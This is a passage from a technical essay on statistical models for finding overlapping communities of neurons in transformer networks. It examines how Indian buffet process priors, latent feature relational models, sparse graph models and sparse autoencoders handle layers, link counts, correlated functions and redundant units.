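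The z-scores that Shilov and colleagues used have a similar side effect. Two neurons that each appear on 10,000 lists share about 10 by chance, so sharing 1,000 gives a z-score of about 313. If one neuron gains a second function that puts it on another 10,000 lists, the number expected by chance doubles and the z-score falls to about 219. This makes their link 30 per cent weaker, even though they appear together as often as before.

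### When depth looks like a community

If links are common between some layers and rare between others, an LFRM without information about layers may reproduce the pattern with columns for "early" and "late" units. A neuron with one function would then have two memberships, one for its function and one for its depth.

One repair is to use the LFRM's covariates X_ij to record the layers of units i and j, so that the memberships only have to explain the remaining pattern. The simplest choice is the number of layers between the two units, but this assumes that a gap of three layers has the same effect everywhere. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* gives reason to doubt this. It studies groups of learned features in the MLP layers of two Gemma 3 models, and finds that the coupling between layers changes with depth but doesn't simply rise or fall. A separate weight for each pair of layers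 would be safer. With 30 layers, that means 465 weights, counting each layer paired with itself.

Covariates change the link probabilities but leave the prior on memberships exchangeable. They can also explain links that the memberships would otherwise explain. If a grammar group lies mostly in late layers, for instance, the covariates for those layers may account for some of the group's links. *Learning Hidden Structures with Relational Models by Adequately Involving Rich Information* (2013) criticises the LFRM on these grounds, arguing that combining known attributes with memberships makes the role of the memberships ambiguous.

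### Using known facts in the prior

A modeller can let known facts change the probability of membership instead of the link probabilities. Kim, Hughes and Sudderth (2012) do this for mixed membership in *The Nonparametric Metadata Dependent Relational Model*. They added facts to the monastery data, such as each novice's rank and dates of arrival and departure. The model could then predict shares for a hypothetical novice with no recorded relations. If he left around the time of Gregory's expulsion, the model placed him mainly with Gregory's faction. A similar model could predict a neuron's memberships from its layer before its links are known, but the neuron's shares would still have to add up to one.

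*Learning Hidden Structures with Relational Models by Adequately Involving Rich Information* proposes a version with full memberships. It gives each object its own stick to break, with the membership probabilities

π_ik = ν_i1 × ν_i2 × … × ν_ik, where ν_ik ~ Beta(∏_f η_fk^φ_if, 1)

Here φ_if is 1 if object i has attribute f and 0 if not, and η_fk is a learned weight for how attribute f affects column k. Suppose the only attribute is "late layer" and its weight is 4 for the first column and 1 for the second. On average, an early neuron joins the first community with probability 0.5 and a late neuron with probability 0.8.

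But the stick-breaking also raises the late neuron's probability of joining the second community from 0.25 to 0.4, even though a weight of 1 should have no effect. The same increase carries over to every later column. The model therefore links preferences that a modeller might want to set separately. Its computation also grows with the square of the number of objects, as in the LFRM.

### A separate coin for each layer

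A natural assumption for a transformer is *partial exchangeability*, which allows units to swap rows only with others in the same layer. *Partially Exchangeable Stochastic Block Models for (Node-Colored) Multilayer Networks* (Durante, Gaffi and colleagues, 2024) builds a network model on this assumption. In one example, the network links members of a Mafia organisation who attended the same summits, and the layers are the organisation's territorial units. The model infers the number of groups, and a group may span several layers, but each person belongs to only one group.

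The hierarchy of beta processes that Thibaux and Jordan introduced can extend the idea to full memberships. Community k has an overall chance q_k, and each layer g has its own chance

p_gk ~ Beta(c q_k, c(1 − q_k))

The probability that a neuron joins the community varies between layers around q_k, and a larger c keeps the layers' probabilities closer together. If m of the first n neurons in a layer have joined, the next one joins with probability (c q_k + m)/(c + n).

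Consider a community with four neurons in layer 18 and four in layer 19. Under the exchangeable IBP, another neuron joins with the same probability whatever its layer, about 8/430,080, or one in 54,000. If q_k equals this probability and c is 100, the probability rises to about one in 3,600 in layers 18 and 19, and falls to about one in 7.8 million in the other layers. A neuron in layer 2 would then need about 2,200 times as much evidence to join as one in layer 18.

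Under this prior, two units in the same layer are always at least as likely to share a community as two units in different layers. Durante and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model. The assumption suits groups that occupy a few layers, but it doesn't suit the group for "an". The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues studied in that group all lie in different layers. The hierarchy also treats the layers themselves as exchangeable, so it treats layers 17 and 18 as no more alike than layers 2 and 18.

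### Using distances between units

Distance-dependent priors can take the order of the layers into account. In the buffet process of Gershman and colleagues, each unit starts as the owner of a random number of dishes. For each dish, every unit is then linked at random to one unit, possibly itself, with nearby units more likely. A unit has the dish if its chain of links leads to the dish's owner.

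For example, suppose three units are in layers 1, 2 and 5, and the weight for copying halves with each layer of distance. For the unit in layer 2, the weights are 1/2 for the unit in layer 1, 1 for itself and 1/8 for the unit in layer 5, so it copies the unit in layer 1 with probability 0.5/1.625 = 0.31. If the unit in layer 1 owns a dish, the unit in layer 2 has it with probability 0.31 and the unit in layer 5 with probability 0.09, counting indirect copying.

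Removing the unit in layer 5 changes the probability for layer 2 to 0.33. In general, the distribution for the remaining units depends on which other units the researcher includes, unlike in the ordinary IBP. Leaving out the last two layers, as Shilov and colleagues did, would therefore change the prior for all the other layers.

The modeller also has to choose a distance. The number of layers between units may be a poor choice, because some of Shilov's groups span about 15 layers. Wang's measure of how strongly one head's output feeds into another could be better, but using it for both the distances and the links would count the same evidence twice.

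Other priors represent the dependence differently. The phylogenetic IBP arranges objects in a tree, where closely related objects tend to share communities, and needs little more computation than the ordinary IBP. A tree can group units by type and then by layer, but it represents a sequence of layers awkwardly, because pairing layer 4 with layer 5 places layer 5 further from layer 6. Gershman and colleagues also describe the *dependent hierarchical beta process*, which mixes several collections of coins according to proximity, and mention a model that uses *Gaussian processes*, distributions over functions that can vary smoothly. With depth as the input to a Gaussian process, a community's membership probability could change gradually from layer to layer, and units in the same layer would remain exchangeable.

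### The prior at the scale of Llama

The IBP also makes assumptions about the number and size of communities, which become important in a large network. Suppose each of the 430,080 neurons has two memberships on average, so α = 2. The formulas from Griffiths and Ghahramani then give:

- **Number of communities:** the harmonic number H_N is about ln(430,080) + 0.577 = 13.55, so the expected number is 2 × 13.55 = 27.
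- **Large communities:** the expected number with exactly j members is 2/j. The sum of 1/j for j up to 128 is 5.43, so 2 × (13.55 − 5.43) = 16 communities have more than 128 members.
- **Neurons in no community:** the proportion is e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of groups. If the expected number under the one-parameter IBP is 3,000, for example, then α = 3,000/13.55 = 221, which means each neuron has an expected 221 memberships.

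The second parameter, β, can raise the number of communities without adding memberships. For large β, the expected number of communities is close to αβ ln(1 + N/β). With α = 2 and β = 195, this is 390 × 7.70, or about 3,000, but the communities would have 287 members on average. If they had only ten members each, as many of the observed groups do, there would be 30,000 memberships in total, or 0.07 per neuron. The last row of the table shows values of α and β that fit this case.

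| α | β | Expected communities | With more than 128 members | Neurons in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27 | 16 | 13.5% |
| 221 | 1 | 3,000 | 1,800 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 195 | 3,000 | 900 | 13.5% |
| 0.07 | 11,900 | 3,000 | 6 | 93% |

The comparison is limited because Shilov and colleagues discarded groups with more than 128 neurons and tested only a small part of the model's behaviour. There may be larger communities they did not report. Even so, the one-parameter IBP cannot produce both thousands of communities and a few memberships per neuron.

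Learning α from the data does not solve this. The probability of a table depends on α only through α^K₊ exp(−α H_N), so the best-fitting α is the number of communities divided by H_N, which is 13.55 here. A table with 3,000 communities of ten neurons each would give an estimate of 221, even though the average neuron has 0.07 memberships. With enough data, the model can still recover the correct table, since the odds of joining an existing community don't depend on α. But the estimate of α would be useless as a measure of multiple membership.

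The two-parameter version corrects the number and size of the communities, but the number of memberships per neuron still follows a Poisson distribution. In the last row of the table, about 29,000 neurons have at least one membership and only about 1,000 of them have two or more. *Restricting exchangeable nonparametric distributions* (Williamson and Ghahramani, 2012) constructs priors that allow other distributions of memberships per object. With these priors, a modeller could allow a few neurons to have many memberships, but neurons in different layers would still be exchangeable.

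### Why exchangeable graphs are dense or empty

Exchangeability also limits how the number of links can grow. Aldous and Hoover showed independently that any infinite graph with exchangeable nodes can be generated by giving each node i a random number U_i between 0 and 1, then linking nodes i and j with probability W(U_i, U_j), where the function W may itself be random. In the LFRM, U_i stands for everything the model draws for unit i, including its memberships.

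Let ε be the average of W over all possible pairs. A sample of n nodes then has ε × n(n − 1)/2 links on average. The graph has no links if ε is zero. Otherwise it is *dense*, meaning that the number of links grows with the square of the number of nodes. Caron and Fox (2014), in *Sparse graphs using exchangeable random measures*, include the LFRM among the models to which this applies. Adding covariates for layers doesn't change this, since the same argument applies to each pair of layers.

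Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 neurons and finds ten links per neuron, which makes ε about 0.01. For all 430,080 neurons, the model would then predict about 4,300 links per neuron and more than 900 million in total.

In a *sparse* graph, the number of links grows more slowly than the square of the number of nodes. Attribution graphs are sparse partly because of how researchers build them. Each of Shilov's lists contains 150 neurons, so it can contribute at most 11,175 pairs. Doubling the width of the layers would roughly quadruple the number of possible pairs but leave that maximum unchanged. The 150-neuron cut-off may not be the only reason, since Arora and colleagues found that language model circuits are sparse when described in terms of neurons.

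The theorem is about growing networks, so it doesn't prevent the LFRM from fitting one network of fixed size. A sufficiently negative constant c can match any number of links. The problem appears when researchers extrapolate from a sample of units or use results from a small model as a prior for a larger one.

### Models for sparse graphs

A simple fix is to divide every link probability by n, which keeps the average number of links per node roughly constant. Orbanz and Roy point out that this is equivalent to generating a dense graph and deleting links at random. It corrects the total number of links but can't produce a power law in the number of links per node.

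In *Edge-exchangeable graphs and sparsity*, Broderick and Cai (2016) treat links as exchangeable instead of nodes. Their models describe a graph as a sequence of links whose order doesn't matter, and they can produce sparse graphs. This fits data in which links arrive one at a time. In Shilov's data, each prompt contributes thousands of related pairs at once, so it would be more natural to treat whole prompts as exchangeable.

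Caron and Fox give each node a positive *sociability* w_i and link two nodes with probability

P(y_ij = 1) = 1 − exp(−2 w_i w_j)

The sociabilities come from a *completely random measure*, which can be pictured as infinitely many points scattered along a line, each with its own sociability. The network's nodes are the points in a window of length s that have at least one link. Most sociabilities are close to zero, so lengthening the window keeps adding nodes with only one or two links. For one common choice of measure, with a parameter σ between 0 and 1, the number of links grows in proportion to s² and the number of nodes in proportion to s^(1+σ). With σ = 0.5, a network with ten times as many nodes has about 22 times as many links, compared with 100 times as many in a dense graph. The model still assumes a form of exchangeability, in which stretches of the line of equal length are interchangeable.

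Ricci, Guindani and Sudderth, in *Thinned random measures for sparse graphs with overlapping communities*, add communities to this model. Each node has shares π_ik that add up to one. For each potential link, both nodes draw a community according to their shares, and the link survives only if they draw the same one. The link probability becomes

P(y_ij = 1) = 1 − exp(−2 w_i w_j Σ_k π_ik π_jk)

These shares are less restrictive than those in the mixed membership blockmodel, because the formula depends only on the products w_i π_ik. Suppose units 1 and 2 belong only to A, have equal sociability and link with probability 0.73. If unit 6 has the same sociability and shares of one half in A and B, it links to unit 1 with probability 0.48. Doubling its sociability raises this to 0.73, so unit 6 can have ties to both communities as strong as those of a unit that belongs to only one. A researcher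 who looked only at the shares would then miss the part of the evidence for its second membership that is in its popularity.

An earlier model by Todeschini and colleagues gives each node a separate strength in each community. These strengths need not add up to one, but the user has to choose the number of communities. Ricci and colleagues compared it with their own model on simulated networks with 15 communities. Their model recovered the memberships more accurately, even when the earlier model had generated the network and was given the correct number of communities. Their model also predicted links better than four alternatives on four real networks.

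None of these sparse models uses an IBP prior, and they do not account for a unit's layer or type unless the modeller adds that information. The time for each round of Ricci's sampler grows with the number of links instead of the number of pairs of nodes, so it could handle tens of thousands of nodes. Ricci and colleagues expect that networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes, such as the neurons in Llama, may need a different algorithm.

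## Independence between functions, links and prompts

Besides exchangeability, the methods described so far rely on four assumptions of independence:

- Given how common each community is, a unit's membership of one gives no information about its membership of another.
- Given the memberships and weights, one link gives no information about another link.
- Each prompt or token is a separate piece of evidence.
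- Ablating a unit has the same effect whether or not other units are working.

Trained networks can break all four, and each failure causes a different error.

### Communities that occur together

The IBP draws each column of Z independently, but the neurons for one function of a network are often a subset of those for another. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, all 16 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for months are among the 28 they found for addition. If each task has its own column, two columns of these sizes would share only 16 × 28/14,336 = 0.03 neurons on average under the IBP.

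The prior also does not adapt to such patterns. Suppose that 20 of 100 units belong to A, 20 belong to B and 19 belong to both, and that the next unit belongs to A. The IBP gives this unit a probability of 20/101, or about 0.2, of belonging to B, even though 19 of the 20 earlier members of A belong to B. If the data are five times as probable when the unit belongs to B, the posterior probability that it does is 0.55 under the IBP and 0.99 under a prior that gives membership in B a probability of 0.95. Abundant data would remove the difference, so the IBP mostly misses shared units for which the evidence is weak.

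Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani (2012), in *Correlated Non-Parametric Latent Feature Models*, add a second layer to represent these patterns. Units join categories, and each category brings a set of communities with it. A table C records which units belong to which categories, a table M records which communities each category contains, and the two together determine Z. The paper tests three versions:

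- In the DP-IBP, each unit belongs to one category and joins all of its communities. A Dirichlet process assigns the categories, and an IBP fills in M.
- In the IBP-IBP, a unit may belong to several categories and joins every community that any of them contains.
- In the noisy-or version, a unit with n categories that contain a community joins it with probability 1 − qⁿ. If q is 0.2, one such category gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.96.

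The table compares these models on hidden values from four data sets. The scores are log likelihoods, so higher is better.

| Model | Joke ratings | Gene activity | Objects in robot images | Indian households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | −45.5 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −2.0 billion |
| IBP | −58.7 | −1.5 | 0.7 | −8.0 billion |
| DP-IBP | −44.0 | −1.4 | 0.8 | −2.7 billion |
| IBP-IBP | −48.6 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −3.0 billion |
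| Noisy-or | −45.6 | −2.0 | 0.7 | −2.6 billion |

On four data sets, the DP-IBP beat the ordinary IBP, but it beat a plain partition only on the jokes data. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani think the difficulty of sampling from the more flexible models is a main reason for such differences. On a fifth data set, of national development statistics, the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which model did best.

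That difficulty matters for counting functions. In a test on artificial images, the noisy-or sampler often produced several copies of the same community. Each copy would give its members an extra membership that doesn't correspond to another function. The copies tend to disappear as the sampler runs, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the data set.

In the IBP-IBP and noisy-or versions, joining another category can only add communities. These priors can therefore represent functions that tend to share units, but not functions that tend to avoid sharing them. Doshi-Velez and Ghahramani leave negative correlations to later work. *Correlated Random Measures* (2015) relaxes the independence assumption differently, with correlated models based on the beta and gamma processes.

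### What a tree can repair

The phylogenetic IBP of Miller and colleagues represents relationships between units but still draws each community's column independently, so it cannot represent a tendency for A and B to occur together.

The units are the leaves of a tree, each at distance 1 from the root. Each community has a membership probability π and a value that starts at zero at the root. Along a branch of length t, the value changes from zero to one with probability 1 − (1 − π)^t, and every unit below the change becomes a member. Each unit therefore belongs to the community with probability π. But if π is 0.1 and two units share the first half of their paths from the root, knowing that one is a member raises the probability that the other is from 0.1 to 0.54.

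Miller and colleagues tested the prior on simulated choices among nine well-known people, arranged in a tree with separate branches for politicians, athletes and film stars. Given the true tree, the model predicted hidden choices better than the IBP until there were 1,000 observations per pair, when the two did about equally well. A tree with the wrong branch lengths also helped, though less. In an example with five observations per pair, the IBP needed many more columns to explain the same choices, so ignoring known relationships can also inflate the number of communities.

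Chen, Gao and Zhao (2013), in *Posterior Contraction Rates of the Phylogenetic Indian Buffet Processes*, prove a related result for measurements of objects that fall into two known groups. Their theorem bounds the squared error in estimating the table of how many communities each pair of objects shares. If only ten of 100 communities cross between the groups, a correct tree reduces this bound by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. If every community crosses, the bound is the same as for the IBP. For a transformer split into early and late layers, the benefit would therefore be smallest when most circuits span both halves.

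A researcher who has already named the functions could transpose the table, with functions as rows and units as columns. The tree would then relate the functions. If one function uses a rare unit, the probability that a second function also uses it is roughly the fraction of the path that the two functions share. If months and weekdays share 90 per cent of their paths, a rare unit used for months has a probability of about 0.9 of also being used for weekdays. This represents dependence between functions, but the researcher has to supply both the functions and the tree.

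### Thousands of links from a few prompts

Miller and colleagues treat links as independent given Z and W. This assumption is hard to defend for links that come from lists of important neurons, because a single list adds to the counts of many pairs. Each list in the study by Shilov and colleagues contains 150 neurons, so it adds one to the counts of 11,175 pairs.

The threshold for a link gives some protection because a link requires several shared prompts, but the links can still all come from the same prompts. Two neurons of average frequency each appear on about 3,500 of the ten million lists and share 1.2 lists by chance, so sharing 11 gives a z-score above the minimum of 8. Eleven prompts with identical lists could thus create 11,175 links, one for each pair of neurons on the list, and the LFRM would treat each link as a separate observation.

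In the six-unit example, unit 6's links to units 4 and 5 each multiplied the odds of its membership in B by 15.4, and together they raised the posterior probability to 0.99. If the same prompts produced both links and the second link adds no information, the probability should be only 0.89. With ten such links, the LFRM would multiply the odds by about 750 billion, while the correct factor would still be 15.4.

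Converting the lists to links also discards information. Lists of neurons form a *bipartite network*, which has two kinds of node, here prompts and neurons, and links only between nodes of different kinds. Connecting neurons that share prompts gives a *one-mode projection*. *Efficiently inferring community structure in bipartite networks* (Larremore, Clauset and Jacobs, 2014) points out that projections consist of overlapping cliques, groups in which every pair is linked. These cliques are extremely improbable under most models of community structure, and very different bipartite networks can have the same projection.

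The table gives two sets of lists for three neurons.

| Prompt | Neurons listed, case 1 | Neurons listed, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 3 | none |

In both cases, each neuron appears twice and each pair appears together once, so the z-scores are identical. But the first case suggests one group of three neurons, while the second suggests three pairs, with each neuron in two of them. *Bi-clique Communities* (2007) explains that this information is lost because a projection contains only correlations between two nodes at a time.

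The limit of five neurons per layer introduces dependence in the opposite direction, because listing one neuron leaves fewer places for the others in its layer. If the five neurons were drawn at random, two neurons in the same layer would appear together 20 per cent less often than independence implies. A group with ten neurons in one layer could never appear in full, and each list would contain at most 10 of its 45 pairs. If a prompt requires two functions whose neurons lie in the same layer, neurons from one function can displace neurons from the other. An LFRM could then learn a negative weight between two communities that do not interfere with each other.

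### Modelling prompts and neurons directly

A model of the original table avoids counting pairs. Let x_pj be 1 if neuron j appears on the list for prompt p. The model has three parts:

- an IBP prior on the table Z, where z_jk is 1 if neuron j belongs to community k;
- a table S, where s_pk is 1 if prompt p uses community k, which happens with probability λ_k;
- a noisy-or that gives the probability that a neuron appears on a list:

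P(x_pj = 1) = 1 − (1 − ε_j) Π_k (1 − ρ_k)^(z_jk s_pk)

Here ρ_k is the chance that community k puts a given member on the list, and ε_j is the chance that neuron j appears for some other reason. The always-on neurons would have a high ε_j.

The parts of this model already exist. Griffiths and Ghahramani describe a model by Wood and colleagues in which unseen diseases cause symptoms through a noisy-or. For neural networks, communities replace diseases, neurons replace symptoms and prompts replace patients. Griffiths and Ghahramani also describe a model by Meeds and colleagues that gives viewers and films separate IBP tables and connects them with weights. Miller and colleagues note that the basic LFRM is the special case of this second model in which the rows and columns are the same objects and share one table.

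Suppose that a prompt uses B but not A, with ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If unit 6 belongs to B, it appears on the prompt's list with probability 0.901. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.01. With prior odds of 0.5, one appearance raises the probability of membership from 0.33 to 0.98, and one absence lowers it to 0.05. The prompt changes unit 6's odds only once, however many other members of B are on the list. In practice, S is also unknown, so the model has to infer which communities a prompt uses from the other units on its list.

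The table for ten million prompts would have 4.3 trillion entries, of which only 1.5 billion would be ones. An algorithm need not visit the zeros individually, because their log probability depends on sums over communities and neurons, as in the noisy-or network model of Mørup and colleagues. Sampling Z and S together would still take a lot of computation.

The noisy-or treats places on a list as unlimited. To account for the quota, a modeller can convert each neuron's probability p_j into odds o_j = p_j/(1 − p_j) and calculate the probability of each possible set of five in a layer:

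P(set L) = Π_{j in L} o_j / Σ_T Π_{j in T} o_j

The sum covers every set T of five neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, but the list holds only one. The first neuron then appears with probability 0.50 instead of 0.9, so its absence is much weaker evidence against membership. With this correction, the shortcut for zeros no longer works. A simpler remedy is to list every neuron whose score exceeds a fixed threshold.

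Larremore and colleagues also fit the bipartite network directly, but they divide each kind of node into non-overlapping groups. Their model corrects for the number of links each node has, because otherwise it tends to sort nodes by that number. The model would reduce the problem of pair counts but would still put a neuron shared by several functions in only one group.

### Tokens that share a context

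The model above still treats prompts as independent once the communities are fixed. Shilov and colleagues used only the last token of each prompt. A study that used every token would have far more rows, but neighbouring tokens share most of their context and often use the same functions.

SAEs make the same assumption of independence. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, prove this by rewriting the training goal as a Bayesian calculation. An SAE approximates the activations x_t at token t by a combination Dz_t of learned directions, and training minimises

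Σ_t [‖x_t − Dz_t‖² + λR(z_t)]

where R penalises codes with many active features. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior proportional to

Π_t exp(−λR(z_t))

The prior has a separate factor for each token, so the codes are independent over time. It also gives the number of active features the same distribution at the start and end of a text.

In two language models, however, Lubana and colleagues found that activations depended on earlier text. The activations' intrinsic dimension, a rough measure of how many concepts they contain, grew steadily with position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80 per cent of the variance in a given token's activations.

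The paper connects this mismatch to *feature splitting*, a known fault in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. It proves that if an accurate SAE allows no more active features than the local dimension of the data, some neighbouring points must receive different codes. It argues, but does not prove, that this result accounts for the splitting seen in practice.

As an alternative, Lubana and colleagues introduce *Temporal Feature Analysis*. An attention layer predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens, and an SAE encodes the new information that remains. They trained the method and several SAEs on a billion token activations from Gemma-2-2B. The method's reconstruction error on stories, web text and code ranged from 0.139 to 0.152, the same range as the best SAE's.

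They then separated the model's activations into slowly and quickly changing parts and measured how closely each code matched them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Three SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part of the new method | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New information in the new method | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The predictable codes also followed the structure of longer passages. In 50 artificial stories, these codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while SAE codes showed little similarity in either case. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable codes linked words according to the correct reading. In 1,000 conversations, they separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly from token to token. A measure of how sharply the codes' path twists was about 2 for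 the predictable codes and 25 to 30 for the SAEs.

Some of this smoothness is built in, because the predictable code mixes information from earlier tokens. A more demanding test used random walks on a graph whose nodes were ordinary words. The model learned the graph from the prompt, and the researchers tried to change its next prediction by replacing the code for one node with the code for another. This worked for four of the nine nodes when they replaced the predictable codes, and for none when they replaced the other codes. The method is limited by its assumption that the new information is independent over time. Also, in a deep layer of Llama, the predictable part did not come to dominate as it did in middle layers, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may suit deep layers better.

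The theorem about neighbouring codes does not apply directly to an IBP model, which has no fixed limit on active communities, but the first result does. If each row of S represents a token and every λ_k is constant, the model treats neighbouring tokens as independent, and the expected number of active communities is the same throughout a text. The model therefore counts a long passage about football as hundreds of separate observations, and it may group neurons that merely respond to the same topic.

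The *Markov Indian buffet process*, which Griffiths and Ghahramani attribute to Van Gael and colleagues, lets each row depend on the one before. If an inactive community becomes active at the next token with probability 0.01, and an active one stays active with probability 0.9, then the community is active on 9 per cent of tokens, in runs that average ten tokens. If tokens were independent, the average run would be 1.1 tokens. A sample of 1,000 tokens from this process estimates how often the community is active about as precisely as 58 independent tokens would.

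This process has little dependence beyond a few dozen tokens, so it may not capture the long contexts in *Priors in Time*. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by taking one token from each document. If they need more tokens, they can resample whole documents to check how much the memberships vary.

### Units that can replace each other

The assumption about effects comes from the experiments that supply the data, which ablate one unit at a time and so can miss units that replace each other.

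If two units with activations h₁ and h₂, each equal to 1 when the unit is working, are in an OR arrangement, either unit is enough to produce the correct output. In an AND arrangement, both are necessary.

| Units working | Output, OR | Output, AND |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 |
| only unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| only unit 2 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Single ablations find both units in the AND arrangement and neither in the OR arrangement. Ablating the two together reveals the OR. The following quantity measures how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the single effects:

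I = M(both) − M(only unit 1) − M(only unit 2) + M(neither)

The value of I is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and 0 if the two contributions add up. A researcher could therefore link two units whenever I is far from zero, as in the gene data that Palla and colleagues analysed.

Attribution can miss the same units. The OR output is M = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂), and its gradient with respect to h₁ is 1 − h₂, which is zero while unit 2 is working. When both units are working, both have an attribution score of zero and would not appear on a list based on these scores. The redundancy that Shilov and colleagues measured among the neurons for "an" must be less complete than in this example, since attribution did find those neurons.

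These missing effects would lead an IBP model to confident errors. In the earlier example, each prompt that uses B but whose list omits unit 6 divides the odds of membership by about ten. If redundancy keeps unit 6 off the list, ten such prompts divide the odds by about ten billion, even though the unit's function hasn't changed.

Testing every pair of neurons isn't feasible in a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, but researchers can instead ablate one unit and recalculate the attribution scores. In the OR example, switching off unit 1 changes the output to M = h₂, so unit 2's score rises from 0 to 1. This also works if unit 2 is normally silent and becomes active only when unit 1 is off, as long as the researcher reruns the model after the ablation.

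Ablating units in pairs can miss larger groups of substitutes. If any one of three units can produce the output, ablating one or two has no effect, and only ablating all three reveals the group. For a small candidate group, researchers can test every subset, as Shilov and colleagues did with six neurons. For a larger group, they can switch off random halves. But a unit with five perfect substitutes affects the output only when all five are off, which happens in one random half out of 32 on average. Large ablations can also damage unrelated computations, so researchers should compare the results with ablations of random sets of the same size from the same layers.

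The likelihood can use these experiments directly. Suppose each member of community k can perform its function with probability r_k, independently of the others. If the researcher ablates a set T, the function survives with probability

P(function k survives) = 1 − Π_{j not in T} (1 − r_k)^(z_jk)

With two members and r_k = 0.8, the function works with probability 0.96 when neither unit is ablated, 0.8 when either one is ablated and 0 when both are. If unit 1 were the only member, ablating it would always stop the function. If the function still works after that ablation, this is evidence for another member, and ablating both units can identify unit 2 as that member.

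## Splitting a shared unit instead of giving it several memberships

In the six-unit example, multiple membership treats unit 6 as one object in two communities. The alternative is to split it into two parts, 6a and 6b, with one function each. The groups {1, 2, 3, 6a} and {4, 5, 6b} contain six and three pairs, so a partition of the seven parts accounts for all nine ties and adds no false ones. It is difficult to find parts that the network really uses. Researchers have looked for them in activations and in weights, and have trained models whose units need less splitting.

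### Two tables that are easy to confuse

Methods that split activations usually learn a *dictionary*, a set of directions that approximately add up to the model's activations. They produce a table with a row for each token and a column for each direction. A modeller can put an IBP prior on this token table or on the membership table Z, whose rows are units, but the two priors mean different things.

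| | Token table | Membership table Z |
|---|---|---|
| Row | a token in a text | a neuron, head or other unit |
| Column | a learned direction | a community of units |
| Two ones in a row | the token activates two directions | the unit belongs to two communities |
| α | expected active directions per token | expected memberships per unit |
| More rows | more text | a larger network |

In the earlier example of two neurons that represent three colours, a token that involves red and blue has two ones in its row of the token table. Neuron 1 responds to all three colours but has no row in that table. Its role appears in the dictionary, where each colour's direction has a nonzero entry for neuron 1. Those entries show which colours the neuron helps to represent, but not which computations it takes part in.

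### Sparse autoencoders as latent feature models

An SAE learns a dictionary together with a fast way to compute each token's code. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the two steps for an activation vector x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector f contains a strength for each direction, and the columns of W_dec are the directions. Training minimises a loss that treats tokens as independent, like the one in *Priors in Time*. *Latent Terms* (2026) uses the sum of the strengths as the penalty:

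‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

Suppose only one direction is present, with length 1 and true strength a. The loss is smallest at a strength of a − λ/2, or at zero if that number is negative. With λ = 0.5, a strength of 2 becomes 1.75 and a strength of 0.2 becomes 0. The penalty therefore removes weak directions and reduces the strength of the others. Some SAEs avoid this reduction by keeping only the k strongest directions for each token.

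An SAE resembles the latent feature models of Griffiths and Ghahramani, which use one table for membership and another for strength. In an SAE, f contains both, since a direction is active when its strength is above zero. But the researcher fixes the dictionary size in advance, and the encoder returns a single code for each token instead of a posterior over codes.

The penalty doesn't depend on how many tokens use a direction. If 200 tokens use one direction, an SAE with spare capacity can replace it with two narrower directions, each used by 100 tokens, without increasing the sum of the strengths. The split then lowers the total loss if it improves reconstruction even slightly.

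### Learning how many directions to use

*Beta-Bernoulli dictionary learning* adds a table of zeros and ones that switches directions on and off. *Flexible Modeling of Latent Task Structures in Multitask Learning* (2012) writes a model of this kind as

x_n = D(s_n ⊙ z_n) + noise

where D is the dictionary, s_n contains strengths, z_n contains zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. With K directions, the zeros and ones have the same prior as in the finite model behind the IBP. As K grows, the model can infer how many directions the data need. *Sparse Infinite Random Feature Latent Variable Modeling* (2022) uses the same prior to choose the number of hidden dimensions in a different type of model.

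An IBP prior would reduce feature splitting but might not stop it. With 1,000 tokens and α = 1, it gives one column with 200 ones a much higher probability than two columns with 100 ones each. To overcome this difference, the split has to make the data about 2.1 times as probable for each of the 200 tokens, on average. However, an activation vector may contain thousands of numbers, and small improvements in the fit to each can together easily exceed this factor.

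Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation*, obtain a similar effect without sampling a posterior. They minimise

‖X − DR‖² + λ₁ × (sum of all strengths) + λ₂ × (sum of each direction's largest strength)

where X contains the data and R the strengths. A direction with a maximum strength of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the last sum, whether one example uses it or a thousand do. Replacing it with two narrower directions of the same maximum strength adds 1.6, so the penalty favours reuse. The method derives this penalty from a yes-or-no variable for each direction, which records whether any example uses it strongly. In an IBP model, by contrast, there is a separate variable for each example and direction, and it controls the reconstruction directly.

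A later paper, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (Zhao, Tang and Li, 2026), compares this method with an SAE and with Bayesian dictionaries. The data were 8-by-8-pixel patches from photographs of objects and of house numbers. The table gives the root-mean-square reconstruction error, with the standard deviation over ten runs where the paper reports one.

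| Method | Objects | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Beta process | 0.127 | 0.121 |
| IBP | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Penalty on the sum of strengths only | 0.112 ± 0.006 | 0.094 ± 0.012 |
| SAE | 0.104 ± 0.016 | 0.091 ± 0.010 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.099 ± 0.009 | 0.090 ± 0.006 |

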